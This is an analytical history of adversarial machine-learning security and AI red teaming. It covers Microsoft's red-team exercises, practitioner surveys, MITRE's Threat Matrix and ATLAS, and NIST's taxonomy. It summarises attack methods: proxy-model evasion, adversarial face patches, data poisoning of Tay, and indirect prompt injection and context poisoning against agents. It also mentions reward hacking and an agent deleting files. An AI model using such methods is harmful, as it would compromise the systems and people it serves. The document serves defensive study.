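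Cloud operators often promise more capacity on a machine than it physically has, because customers seldom use their full share at the same moment. The model's task was to keep this practice safe. If the team could find requests that the model would wrongly pack together, the team could overload a machine without attacking the machine's own defences. The table is based on ATLAS's published case study and Anderson's account.

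| Step | What the team did | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gathered information about the model behind the service | Ordinary method, aimed at a model |
| Access | Logged in with a valid account, on the assumption that a real attacker could steal a password | Ordinary intrusion |
| Collection | Found the training data and what it needed for a working copy of the model | Ordinary method, aimed at a model |
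| Exfiltration | Took that material away | Ordinary intrusion |
| Offline attack | Searched its own copy for requests that the model would misjudge | Specific to machine learning |
| Online attack | Sent the chosen requests to the live service | Specific to machine learning |
| Effect | Ran programs that used as much processor time and memory as they could, which starved other jobs on the same machine | Ordinary denial of service, made possible by the model's mistake |

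According to AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities, the operation "interleaved" traditional techniques, such as finding a valid account and exfiltrating data, with offline and online evasion attacks. By a rough count, only two of the seven steps needed any knowledge of adversarial machine learning. But those two mattered a great deal, because an intruder who could only read the training data would have had no obvious way to use it to cause an outage.

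The team ran the search on its own copy, where Microsoft's logs could not record it. The team gained the white-box access it needed through ordinary theft, using an account that could read files its owner probably did not need. An ordinary limit on that account's file access would have stopped the attack early.

Biggio and Roli's classification treats evasion as a violation of integrity, but the harm in this exercise was to availability. The same overload could have happened without an attacker, if an employee with an unusual but honest job had sent a request that the model misjudged. That would have counted as an accident under Microsoft's 2019 paper, but the team's findings would still have helped to prevent it.

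A second published exercise involved much less ordinary intrusion. According to PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Edge AI Evasion*, Azure's red team tested a new product for running AI on devices outside the data centre by using an automated system that kept altering an image to make the model misclassify it. Companies choose which exercises to publish, so neither case shows how often such attacks succeed.

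### Counterfit and the evasion competition

Few organisations could hire a team like Google's, so much depended on whether other firms' security staff could run these attacks themselves. By 2020, free software libraries such as CleverHans, SecML and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox could generate adversarial examples. Siva Kumar and colleagues noted that such tools offered some testing against white-box and black-box attackers, and wanted future work to cover model stealing, model inversion and membership inference as well. The libraries suited researchers better than the security analysts who would have to use them. Only 5 of the 28 organisations in the interviews had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning.

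Microsoft built Counterfit, an open-source tool that automates security tests of AI systems. Its staff had written separate attack scripts for individual models and gradually combined them into one program. Testers use typed commands to select a target model and choose attacks from existing libraries, much as penetration testers do with tools for ordinary software. Microsoft released Counterfit publicly in May 2021, though the company's 2023 account dates the release to 2020. Microsoft later worked with MITRE to build Counterfit into MITRE's tools.

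The company also hosted an annual Machine Learning Evasion Competition. Contestants tried to alter malicious programs so that machine-learning detectors would classify them as harmless, and the altered programs still had to work. Many academic attacks change an input in ways that would break a real file, but a criminal needs the malware to run. The organisers therefore restricted Φ, the set of permitted alterations in Biggio and Roli's formula, to changes that a real attacker could use. A later round added phishing pages, which are fake websites that trick people into revealing their passwords.

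By 2023 the best-known contest targeted language models instead. NVIDIA's *Strength in Numbers* describes the Generative Red Team Challenge at the hacker convention DEF CON, where the organisers expected thousands of people to probe models from several companies. Contests and free tools make the techniques easier to learn, but their popularity with hackers does not show that companies were testing the models they sold. Interviews and questionnaires are better evidence of whether companies were doing so.

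### What practitioners said they did

Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for Microsoft, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. They spoke to the developer in charge of machine-learning models and the person responsible for security, who in some organisations were the same person. Only 6 of the 28, all large organisations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to the problem of attacks on machine learning. One analyst worried mainly about targeted phishing emails and malware, and found attacks on machine learning "futuristic" by comparison.

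The study gives two versions of its most quoted figure. In the introduction, 25 of 28 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems and wanted guidance. In the findings, the figure is 22 of 25, because three government organisations did not give a satisfactory answer. The accompanying table matches the findings, with 22 organisations answering that they did not secure these systems and 3 that they did. The smaller figure is more likely to be right. The two proportions are close (89 and 88 per cent), but Dark Reading generalised from a few dozen interviews when it reported that almost 90 per cent of organisations did not know how to secure their systems.

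The organisations in the sample would be expected to be better prepared than most. Ten were cybersecurity firms, 22 worked in fields such as finance and healthcare where security matters most, and the study covered only organisations with fairly mature machine learning. Few of them were prepared, which suggests that organisations in general were no better prepared, although most of the sample was based in the United States or Europe and none were start-ups.

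The interviewers also asked which of the eleven attacks in Microsoft's taxonomy would hurt the organisation most. Poisoning came first with 10 votes, followed by model stealing with 6. Adversarial examples, which had made the field famous, received 2, and nobody chose supply-chain attacks, which Microsoft's own guidance lists as Critical. The votes add up to 29, although there were only 28 organisations and each could pick only one attack. Some security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning libraries already resisted attacks, and some organisations that rented their models expected the provider to make them robust.

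Two years later, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues published a larger study, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022). They sent an anonymous questionnaire of 32 questions to people who worked with machine learning and received 139 usable replies. Respondents described their most pressing security challenge before seeing any mention of a specific attack. They raised general data concerns most often, and ordinary security problems such as access control more often than attacks on machine learning. Twenty-four of the 139 (17.3%) said that someone had circumvented an AI system where they worked.

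Grosse and colleagues then read what those 24 people had written. Six described data breaches, 4 described ordinary attacks such as the theft of computing power, and 9 gave no usable detail. Only 5 described attacks on machine learning, 3 of them evasion and 2 poisoning. Two of the evasion cases concerned image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. The most convincing case was a poisoning in which workers labelling training data at a partner company felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the labelling.

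So about one respondent in 28 reported an attack that an academic in the field would recognise. That figure is not a reliable rate for industry. The researchers recruited mostly by direct message and partly in online communities of machine-learning practitioners, including one formed around the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a tool for these attacks. Nine people looked at the questionnaire and declined because they knew too little about the subject, had never met it or thought it irrelevant to their work. Both facts suggest that people who already cared about attacks were more likely to answer, which may have raised the figure. However, 35 respondents were academics with no industry experience, who had had little chance to witness an incident, and including them may have lowered it.

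Self-selected samples are better at showing that something happens than how often it does. One detailed account of sabotaged labels is enough to establish that insiders do poison data, however the respondent came to be in the sample. Comparisons within the sample are also more informative than totals. Respondents who reported knowledge of adversarial machine learning worried more about each real attack and had more defences in place, whereas organisation size made no significant difference to the number of defences. Grosse and colleagues acknowledged that the direction of causation is unclear, because worried people also read about the subject. To check for general nervousness, they included a made-up attack, which respondents rated significantly less relevant than the real ones.

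Respondents who dismissed an attack often gave legitimate threat-modelling reasons, some of which are surely correct. Those who thought poisoning irrelevant most often said that outsiders could not reach their training data, and many who were unconcerned about model stealing said that their model would be useless to anyone else. Security staff also had more immediate problems. Anderson told Dark Reading that people busy with phishing, ransomware and software updates wondered what recognising a tabby cat had to do with them.

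In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) used interviews to explore why people do nothing about security. They recruited 21 data scientists and engineers through the freelance marketplace Upwork and paid each $89 for a 90-minute interview. The interviewers did not mention security while asking about people's training and current projects, to see whether anyone would bring it up. They were looking for obstacles, not measuring how common each one was, so the small sample matters less than it would in a survey.

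Mink and colleagues found obstacles at three stages. First, people rarely learned about the attacks, because neither their projects nor their legal obligations required it and most of the teaching material was research papers. Several believed that machine learning and security were completely separate fields. Second, they could not tell whether they were at risk. Almost none had tested a model against an attacker before release, or considered doing so, and none reported monitoring a deployed model for attacks. Third, their employers had not clearly made anyone responsible for defending models, and the machine-learning and security teams seldom talked to each other.

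Because hardly anyone monitors for attacks, the small number reported in Grosse's questionnaire is weak evidence that attacks are rare. Still, a company could reasonably wait for better defences. Mink and colleagues explain that many practical defences fail once the attacker knows about them, and that those with mathematical guarantees often make the model less accurate or more complex. Most of the people in these interviews, though, had not got as far as weighing whether to wait.

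A newer survey agrees with Mink's interviews but adds little weight to them because it had only 12 respondents. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed professionals recruited through a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a university alumni message board. They reported that a background in security was associated with concern about attacks, while a background in machine learning was not. The p-values were 0.017 and 0.035 for the two measures of security background, and 0.056 and 0.101 for the two measures of machine-learning background. With so few respondents, one or two different answers could move a result across the conventional threshold of 0.05.

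*AI Security Priorities* (2026) cites the World Economic Forum's cybersecurity survey for 2025, in which 66% of organisations expected AI to affect cybersecurity significantly in the coming year and 37% had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them. This doesn't show that adoption had tripled from Microsoft's 3 organisations out of 25, because the two surveys asked different people different questions, and a process for assessing tools may be no more than a questionnaire sent to the supplier. The survey does suggest that most organisations still lacked even a process that basic.

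Practitioners also did not sort failures as Microsoft's taxonomy had. Grosse and colleagues found that their respondents often did not distinguish attacks from benign failures. Six who thought evasion was relevant said it was not a security issue, and one of them suggested overfitting, a common training fault. Another described something like poisoning, in which a single malware family had become so common in the training data that the new model did worse than the old one, but the cause was a badly configured filter.

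### From attackers to harmful answers

Once language models arrived, red teams began to test for harms beyond security. In 2023, Microsoft described AI red teaming as an "umbrella term" for probing both security and what the company calls responsible AI, which includes fairness and harmful content. Testers now imitated ordinary users as well as attackers, because a chatbot can produce something offensive or dangerous for a person who means no harm. Researchers had started to red-team language models for harmful output in 2022, and corporate security teams took up the practice as their companies prepared to release products.

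Dozens of security and responsible-AI specialists spent hundreds of hours testing Microsoft's new Bing chatbot before its release, after a separate round of testing on GPT-4, the OpenAI model underneath. Testing the model alone shows early on what it can do and how people might misuse it. Testing the finished product also covers the search engine, filters and instructions that Microsoft added around the model. The testers had to learn to repeat their attempts, because the system might refuse a request once and grant it the next time, whereas an ordinary software exploit generally works every time or not at all. Microsoft says that its red team passes each problem to a separate group, which measures how serious it is, and that other staff then work on a remedy.

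"Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products" (Microsoft, 2025) summed up this experience. According to the paper, the team grew out of earlier red-team work at the company and at first looked mainly for traditional security flaws and evasion attacks on classifiers. The paper's five case studies show how far the work had moved. In one, testers found a security flaw in a video-processing application, caused by an outdated software component, that a conventional red team might also have caught. In two others, which involved no attacker, they checked how a chatbot answers a user in distress and whether an image generator shows men and women in stereotyped roles when the prompt does not mention gender.

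The paper also gives a scheme for describing a test, in which the "actor" is the person the testers imitate, who may be a scammer or an ordinary chatbot user. Microsoft had therefore dropped the requirement of malice that kept accidents out of its bug bar, but a test still consisted of a person doing something to a system and someone judging the result. The fault in OpenAI's boat would be hard to find that way, because no user's request set it circling. A tester would have had to watch the agent for a whole race and compare its behavior with what the designers wanted.

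Other companies widened their work in the same direction. Forbes reported that Meta used 350 red teamers in July 2023, including outside experts. Meta's team had begun by testing hate-speech filters. In 2019 the model was supposed to catch offensive posts written by users, whereas a generative model can write them itself. NVIDIA now describes red teaming of language models as people trying inputs to see whether the outputs depart from acceptable standards, and it uses the findings in decisions about releasing models. Its free testing tool, garak, covers more than 120 categories of vulnerability.

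At least one company has since included misaligned behaviour in its description of the work. In announcing an alliance with outside testers, Microsoft says that testing advanced AI increasingly involves "alignment failures", along with multilingual harms and patterns of abuse in particular fields.

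## The Adversarial ML Threat Matrix and MITRE ATLAS

A red team's report helps only if the people who defend the network can use it. Security analysts, who watch a company's systems for signs of a break-in, already had a standard way to describe ordinary intrusions in ATT&CK, a catalogue of intruders' methods that MITRE released in 2015. They had nothing similar for attacks on machine learning until October 2020, when Microsoft, MITRE and eleven other organisations published the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which copied ATT&CK's form. MITRE relaunched it in 2021 as ATLAS.

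### Why the catalogue copied ATT&CK

ATT&CK is a table. Each column is a tactic, the aim of one step in an intrusion, and the entries below it are techniques for achieving that aim. Suppose criminals email an employee a link to a fake login page, enter the company's network with the stolen password, change the account's settings to keep their access, and encrypt the company's files for ransom. An analyst would record phishing and valid accounts under initial access, account manipulation under persistence, and data encrypted for impact under impact. Techniques have fixed identifiers (Valid Accounts is T1078), so two companies can compare break-ins without misunderstanding each other. An analyst can also use the table to check which techniques the company's monitoring would detect. MITRE bases the entries on "real-world observations" of intruders' behaviour (MITRE, 2026).

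By 2020 ATT&CK was widely used. Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* cited a survey by the University of California, Berkeley, and the security firm McAfee, in which more than 80 per cent of companies used ATT&CK in their security response programmes.

Microsoft published the matrix's first public description on 22 October 2020. Under the heading "Primary audience is security analysts", it wrote that "securing ML systems is an infosec problem" and that the goal was "to position attacks on ML systems in a framework" in which analysts could orient themselves. The matrix used ATT&CK's structure so that analysts would not have to learn a new one. Analysts also needed persuading, since some in Microsoft's 28 interviews had considered attacks on machine learning a future problem.

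Pin-Yu Chen, who contributed to the matrix for IBM, explained why existing tools were not enough. According to TechTalks' *The security threat of adversarial machine learning is real* (2020), a scanner can search a program for the fingerprints of known malware, but a weakness in a neural network is spread across thousands or millions of parameters, with no such fingerprint. Jonathan Spring of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, another partner, told Dark Reading that a company could still check for people probing its machine-learning systems "without really knowing too much about how the machine learning is working".

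The case for urgency was weaker than the case for the format. Microsoft quoted a prediction by the research firm Gartner that, through 2022, 30 per cent of "all AI cyberattacks" would use poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial samples. The project's own files, MITRE's *advmlthreatmatrix initial release*, shortened this to 30 per cent of cyberattacks, a much larger claim. Eidson's *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft* later repeated the mistake.

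Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief futurist, was more cautious. In an interview that MITRE published for the launch, he said that the risks of AI were often overstated, that adversaries did not usually turn to AI first, and that people in the power industry joke that the electric grid's most dangerous adversary is the squirrel. He mentioned that an AI system might fail with no malicious actor involved, but then talked about keeping AI safe from attackers. Mikel Rodriguez, then at MITRE and later at Google DeepMind, said in the same interview that there would be "plenty of big problems ahead" that the initiative was not addressing.

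Treating adversarial machine learning as an information-security problem largely determined what the catalogue would contain. An ATT&CK-style table lists an attacker's steps, so it included none of the six unintentional failures that Microsoft had described in 2019.

### The seven columns of 2020

The matrix had seven tactics. MITRE asked readers to read each one as applying to the machine-learning part of a network, so that persistence, for example, meant persistence in the machine-learning subsystem. It printed techniques specific to machine learning in orange and techniques from ATT&CK in white. The table uses the same division as the launch files.

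| Tactic | Specific to machine learning | From ATT&CK |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Reading what the target publishes; finding its models; gathering similar datasets; using the physical environment; replicating the model; stealing the model | None |
| Initial access | Supplying a pre-trained model with a backdoor | Exploiting a public-facing application; valid accounts; phishing; external remote services; trusted relationships |
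| Execution | Getting the victim to run an unsafe model | Execution through an API; attacks on ordinary software flaws |
| Persistence | Leaving an unsafe model in place | Manipulating accounts; implanting a container image |
| Evasion | Evasion; model poisoning; data poisoning | None |
| Exfiltration | Extracting training data through queries; stealing the model | Insecure storage |
| Impact | Defacement; denial of service | Stolen intellectual property; encrypting data; shutting systems down |

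In reconnaissance, attackers can use public sources to learn what kind of model they face. If a company's blog post mentions "deep learning", an attacker knows which family of attacks is likely to work. The attacker can then copy the model through queries or adapt a public one. MITRE calls this replication when the copy is less accurate than the original and stealing when it is as good. Model stealing also appears under exfiltration, because an attacker may steal a model either to prepare another attack or for the model itself. Microsoft had found that attackers usually stole a model to help them evade it.

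The initial access column lists mostly ordinary intrusion methods, such as phishing. The new entry is a pre-trained model with a hidden flaw, which a company downloads and installs itself. The execution column describes how such a model can also harm the computer it runs on. Engineers often save models as pickles, a Python file format that can contain code, and loading a tampered pickle runs the attacker's code. The attacker keeps this access as long as the model stays installed, so MITRE lists unsafe models again under persistence.

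The evasion column comes entirely from machine learning research. MITRE separates offline evasion, where the attacker works on a copy "without the fear of tripwires", from online evasion against the live system. Poisoning is also in this column, which is odd because it happens earlier, during training. MITRE seems to have put it there because a poisoned model will later miss what the attacker wants it to miss. Exfiltration covers model theft, membership inference and model inversion. Impact ranges from vandalism to "sponge examples", inputs that waste a language system's energy and slow it down.

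According to the headings in these files, 16 entries are specific to machine learning and 13 come from ATT&CK. The labels are rough, so these totals are only a rough guide. For example, MITRE marks execution through an API (the interface programs use to query a service) as an ATT&CK technique, but describes it almost entirely in terms of model theft, inversion and evasion. It labels defacement as specific to machine learning, although attackers had been defacing websites for decades.

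Common corruption, one of the accidental failures in Microsoft's list, also appears in the matrix, but as a strategy an attacker may choose for evasion. MITRE gives the example of adding white noise to a background. The model's error is the same in both, but to record it in the matrix, an analyst would have to know that somebody had added the noise on purpose.

MITRE warned that the matrix listed "only known bad", did not yet prescribe defences, and did not show which risks mattered most. Analysts who wanted to rank flaws still had to use something like Microsoft's bug bar.

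### The seven cases at launch

Seven case studies accompanied the matrix.

| Case | Who did it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI | An outside security researcher | Registered an account on a misconfigured code repository |
| GPT-2 | Two machine-learning researchers | Rebuilt a language model before OpenAI had fully released it |
| Proofpoint | Two researchers | Copied an email filter and used the copy to get past the original |
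| Tay | Twitter users | Taught a chatbot to post abuse |
| Azure service | Microsoft's red team | Disrupted an internal cloud service |
| Edge AI | Microsoft's red team | Altered an image until a new product misclassified it |
| Face identification | MITRE's red team | Made a commercial service mistake one face for another |

Of the seven cases, only Tay involved people who meant harm. Three others were exercises by red teams at Microsoft or MITRE, and three were by outside researchers. Microsoft described the matrix as "grounded in real attacks on ML Systems", and MITRE wrote that the cases showed attacks "being seen in-the-wild". The systems were real, but only Tay supported the claim about attacks in the wild. Companies seldom publish the attacks they suffer, and the organisers used the cases they had. Four of the seven concerned a Microsoft system or came from MITRE's own team.

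The face-identification exercise uses techniques from both halves of the matrix. MITRE's team wanted a commercial service to mistake one person for another chosen person. The team began with reconnaissance to gather information about the model. It then used a valid account, an ATT&CK technique, to obtain the list of identities the service could recognise, because an attacker has to know whom it can impersonate. Next, the team trained a proxy model on open-source data, which corresponds to gathering datasets and replicating the model.

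The team used the proxy to design a printed patch to place in front of the camera. This step combines the matrix's entry on the physical environment with offline evasion. A patch that works in one photograph may fail when the camera angle or lighting changes, so the team optimised the patch over many such changes at once. In the notation of Biggio and Roli, the team looked for the patch p that maximises the average of A(t(x, p), θ′) over a set of changes t. Here x is the scene, t(x, p) is the patched scene after the change, θ′ stands for the proxy model, and A measures how strongly that model prefers the chosen wrong identity.

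Finally, the team used an ATT&CK technique, sending the patched images through the service's exposed API, to carry out an online evasion attack. The service returned the identity the team had chosen. MITRE gave no figure for how often the patch worked.

An analyst could use this account to see where the defenders had a chance to detect the attack. The request for the full list of identities and the unusual images sent to the API both reached the company's systems. MITRE designed the patch on its own computers, where the company could not have seen it.

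In the Proofpoint case, Will Pearce and Nick Landers collected the scores that the company's spam and malware filter wrote into email headers, then trained a copy of the filter on the messages and their scores. They used the copy to find what raised a message's score and wrote malicious emails that the real filter rated favourably. The attack came 15 years after the first papers on getting spam past a filter. Microsoft's 2019 guidance had warned against returning such detailed scores.

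Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, protected its source code with a password but let anyone register an account. Mossab Hussein, a security researcher, registered and found login credentials and keys to storage that held 70,000 video samples. Dark Reading called him an attacker. MITRE stated that the case involved no adversarial machine learning, but included it because someone with access to the training data could have made the model misclassify whatever they chose, and because ordinary precautions would have prevented the breach.

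The GPT-2 case is the hardest to recognise as an attack. OpenAI released the language model in stages, holding back the largest version. Before that version came out, two researchers gathered data similar to what the company had described, changed the training objective of a public model called Grover to match GPT-2's, and trained their own replica. In a September 2020 draft, MITRE (2020) wrote that OpenAI had called the model "too dangerous to release", a phrase missing from the launch version. The replication defeated OpenAI's plan for a gradual release, but nobody broke into a system, damaged one or stole a secret, so it's hard to name the security property that the replication violated.

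### Tay

Tay was a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016 to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Earlier chatbots had followed scripts, but Tay learned from the people who talked to it. Microsoft took it down within 24 hours because it was posting offensive messages.

The 2020 case study describes a coordinated attack by ordinary Twitter users who wanted to deface Tay and did so by exploiting how it learned. The matrix cites Tay again as its example of defacement. The current ATLAS version, which PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning* reproduces, marks the case as an incident and identifies the actors as users of 4chan, an anonymous message board. It divides the attack into four steps. The users had access to the model through Twitter. Their conversations gave them a way into the training data. They then repeatedly sent racist and offensive messages, partly with Tay's "repeat after me"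 command, which made the bot repeat whatever they wrote. Finally, Tay produced similar language unprompted in conversations with innocent users.

This classification correctly reflects that people coordinated and intended the result. The case study also identifies the channel they used, so a company planning a similar bot knows to ask who can add to its training data and whether anyone checks what they add. Microsoft's 2019 review questions for engineers included who can add to the training data, and answering that question well would probably have prevented most of the damage.

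Tay fits MITRE's *Poison Training Data* only loosely, though. *Poison Training Data* describes an attack that plants a weakness in a model, which may be hard to detect and which the attacker later activates with a trigger. Tay's problem needed no trigger, and anyone on Twitter could see it within hours. Some of the offensive messages may not have come from learning at all, since a bot can repeat an insult on command without having learned it. MITRE does not say how much of Tay's abuse was repetition and how much was learned.

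Calling the episode an attack also takes attention away from what Microsoft had built. In the SpamBayes attack, poisoned emails made the filter worse at its job of telling spam from real mail. Tay's job, as far as the case study shows, was to learn to talk like its users, and it did this fairly well. Microsoft wanted an entertaining companion that picked up its users' style without their worst language, but nothing in the learning process that MITRE describes told Tay to leave that language out. The result looks a lot like the "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome" that Microsoft would later use to define an accident.

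If the same users had been just as abusive without any plan, Tay would have learned the same language, and Microsoft would still have had to take the bot down. But a matrix of adversary techniques would have had no place to record the incident.

A security engineer could reply that hostile users were certain to turn up on Twitter, so a competent designer would have treated them as part of the environment. I think that is right, and it is a good argument for the kind of threat modelling that Microsoft later adopted, but it doesn't show that hostility was the whole problem. The matrix prompts engineers to filter users' messages and limit who can teach the bot, which are repairs for poisoning. It doesn't prompt them to change what the bot learns to do, which a badly specified objective would also require.

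### What counted as evidence

MITRE asked contributors of new cases to consider three conditions. The attack should exploit a vulnerability that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a machine-learning system, it should target a "production, commercial" system, and the contributor should have permission to publish it. The GPT-2 case does not obviously meet the first two, since the researchers compromised no system and the version they copied had not yet been released. MITRE therefore did not apply the conditions very strictly to its own launch cases.

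Rodriguez defended the insistence on real events. If a red team tries to imagine every possible vulnerability, he said, "you'll never get anywhere". The rule helps analysts, who have little time and many warnings to choose from, but it makes the catalogue lag behind research and depend on who is willing to publish. The September draft had included an exercise by the German company Bosch, whose team extracted a model from a device by feeding false data to its sensor. By October, a Microsoft exercise on a similar product had replaced it, though a launch page for beginners still linked to the Bosch case.

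The first condition would exclude a failure like that of OpenAI's boat because no one exploited a vulnerability. It would exclude reward hacking in a product with millions of users for the same reason, even if the company had documented the behavior, shown the losses and offered to publish the logs.

MITRE later described its standard in somewhat different ways. MITRE's *ATLAS*, an early description, based the catalogue on real-world observations, demonstrations by red teams and security groups, and "the state of the possible from academic research". A November 2023 fact sheet, MITRE (2023), mentions only "real-world attack observations and realistic demonstrations", the latter from red teams and security groups.

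MITRE nevertheless kept techniques known only from research. In September 2025 it began to label each technique by the strength of the evidence for it. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines a technique as Feasible if it has worked in a research setting, Demonstrated if a red team or similar group has shown it on a realistic system, and Realized if a threat actor has used it in a real incident. Readers can now tell real attacks from experiments, which addresses the main objection to the 2020 set. By these definitions, Tay would be the only launch case with Realized techniques.

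### From the Threat Matrix to ATLAS

MITRE's accounts differ on when the matrix became ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems). Eidson says that MITRE, Microsoft and their partners released version 2.0 under the new name in spring 2021. MITRE's release note for the new website, *June 2021* (2021), records its official launch in June. The catalogue's current data file, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), lists the first ATLAS entries as created on 13 May 2021. The partners probably finished the new version in the spring and MITRE launched it in June, so June 2021 is the date to use.

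Christina Liaghati of MITRE told Eidson that the project needed "a stronger name to foster even more community adoption". Eidson's article is mostly about theft. It presents AI systems as valuable intellectual property that rivals and foreign states may copy, and describes plans to watermark them. It treats the AI system as something to protect from outside threats.

The new version also had a different structure, with 16 tactics, 14 of which came from ATT&CK. The other two, now called AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, exist only in ATLAS. Model access ranges from full knowledge of a model's internals to control of the place its camera is pointed at, and corresponds roughly to the knowledge that Biggio and Roli write as θ. Attack staging covers preparation, such as training a proxy model, poisoning the target or crafting adversarial data. MITRE notes that attackers can do some of this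 offline, which makes it hard to prevent.

The new columns changed how Microsoft's Azure exercise is classified. The 2020 matrix classed both the search on the copied model and the attack on the live service as evasion. The ATLAS version, which PromptRiskDB also reproduces, lists the offline search as White-Box Optimization, under attack staging. It puts the connection to the API under model access, the trial run on the live service under Verify Attack, and the final use under Evade AI Model, which is part of impact. An analyst can now see more easily which steps happen out of the defender's sight. Poisoning has also moved, and the current Tay case lists it under persistence.

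### Generative AI and agents

ATLAS grew slowly at first. It had 13 case studies in June 2021, and MITRE's *October 2021* (2021) raised the total to 15 with studies of backdoors in mobile apps and attacks on antivirus software. Later additions included serious crimes, such as an attack on a facial-recognition system used by a foreign tax authority, which the 2023 fact sheet says caused losses of more than $77 million.

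In November 2023 MITRE and Microsoft added techniques for attacks on generative AI, mainly large language models. MITRE (2023) announced three new case studies with them:

- A researcher could hide instructions on a website so that ChatGPT, reading the site through a plugin, would follow them and leak the user's conversation. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker's text reaches the model through material it reads on someone's behalf.
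- In PoisonGPT, researchers altered a pre-trained language model to state false facts and uploaded it to the largest public collection of models, where anyone might have downloaded it.
- MathGPT, a service that used GPT-3 to answer mathematics questions, let a user's prompt reach the computer behind it and expose the key that paid for its access to GPT-3. Its operators fixed the flaw after disclosure.

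These cases could have come from people demonstrating the weakness, or coming across it, at least as plausibly as from criminals, so the mixture had changed little since 2020. The announcement did say that MITRE's work on sharing incident reports would now cover the "broader AI assurance space", including reliability, robustness, safety and fairness, so organisations could share reports of accidents too. The matrix itself was not widened in this way, and all 16 tactic definitions in the 2026 file begin with the words "The adversary is".

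The catalogue grew much faster from 2025. MITRE's September 2025 release had 33 case studies, and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, citing MITRE's changelog, gives 42 for November. For 2026, MITRE's data file confirms 16 tactics, and Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026), which credits MITRE, gives the number of techniques. The number of case studies comes from *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide to the May release by the training company CyberDefenders. That guide is not fully reliable on details, since it says Microsoft's team rebuilt the Azure model by querying it, when the team had found the model file through a valid account.

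| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 | MITRE |
| October 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 15 | MITRE |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 | MITRE |
| November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 42 | Vectra AI |
| Mid-2026 | 16 | 101 | 77 | 57 | MITRE for tactics, Expel for techniques, CyberDefenders for cases |

The 16 tactics of 2026 differ slightly from the 16 of 2021. MITRE wrote its own AI versions of ten ATT&CK tactics in January 2022, then added four more between October 2023 and October 2025. The most recent is lateral movement, which means spreading from one system to others. In its definition, MITRE notes that AI agents, programs that use a language model to take actions such as sending email or running code, may be valuable targets because they often have more permissions than a standard user account.

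Part of the growth reflects extra effort at MITRE and a larger pool of contributors, who would find more cases even if the rate of attacks stayed the same. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, describe a project called Secure AI that MITRE began in 2024 with companies including Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Siemens. By their count, it helped develop, update and expand the matrix with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. MITRE also moved to monthly releases.

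Many of the new entries concern agents. In September 2025 MITRE added 15 techniques and sub-techniques developed with the security company Zenity. Several cover stealing passwords from an agent's configuration or finding out which tools it can use. In *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, an adversary gets an agent to send data out through its own tools. *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers attacks on the text an agent works from, such as its stored memory, that let an adversary "persistently change the behavior of the target agent". *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* covers planting misleading documents or hidden instructions where an agent's tools will retrieve them.

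The definition of context poisoning comes close to describing misalignment, because the agent keeps acting against its owner's wishes. But an adversary must have caused the change in behaviour. None of the 15 entries covers an agent that departs from its instructions when nobody has tampered with it, for example by deleting files it should have kept.

Another 2026 addition, a case study of SesameOp to which Zenity contributed, involves no flaw in the AI. SesameOp is a backdoor whose operators sent their commands through OpenAI's Assistants API, so that the traffic looked like normal use of an AI service. This is an ordinary intrusion that used an AI company's servers as a relay. ATT&CK now includes AI techniques as well. In 2020 MITRE noted that the Threat Matrix was not yet part of ATT&CK, and MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques among the additions to ATT&CK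 in October 2026.

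## NIST's taxonomy and its definition of an attack

To use MITRE's catalogue of what adversaries do, people need to agree on who counts as an adversary and what counts as an attack. A year before the Threat Matrix, NIST, which maintains cybersecurity standards for the US federal civilian government, had proposed definitions of both. *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019) arranged the field's concepts in a hierarchy and added a glossary with 104 entries. Elham Tabassi worked at NIST, and her four co-authors worked for MITRE at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence.

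NIST released the draft, NISTIR 8269, on 30 October 2019, within weeks of Microsoft's two lists of failures. Microsoft had listed six accidents alongside eleven attacks, but Tabassi and colleagues listed only attacks and explained why in one sentence of the introduction.

### A survey of surveys

Tabassi and colleagues searched by keyword for surveys of adversarial machine learning, read more than a dozen, and collected the themes and terms that seemed most common. They relied mainly on five surveys, including Biggio and Roli's, and added eight other works, the earliest by Barreno and colleagues in 2006. Where definitions of a term differed, they preferred the more recent, more general or more common one.

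This is a sensible way to write a glossary, because a standard vocabulary should match the words people already use, but it is a weaker way to decide what the vocabulary should cover. Tabassi and colleagues noted that the surveys often cited the same earlier papers, so several surveys that agree may be repeating one source. Any topic that all of them left out would also be missing from the glossary. Microsoft had drawn on the alignment literature for its list of accidents, but none of the 30 works in NIST's reference list is a paper on alignment.

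The draft also needed editing. Although Tabassi and colleagues said they would leave out named algorithms, the glossary includes several, such as the one-pixel attack. Gradient ascent moves towards a function's maximum, but its glossary entry describes a way to find a minimum.

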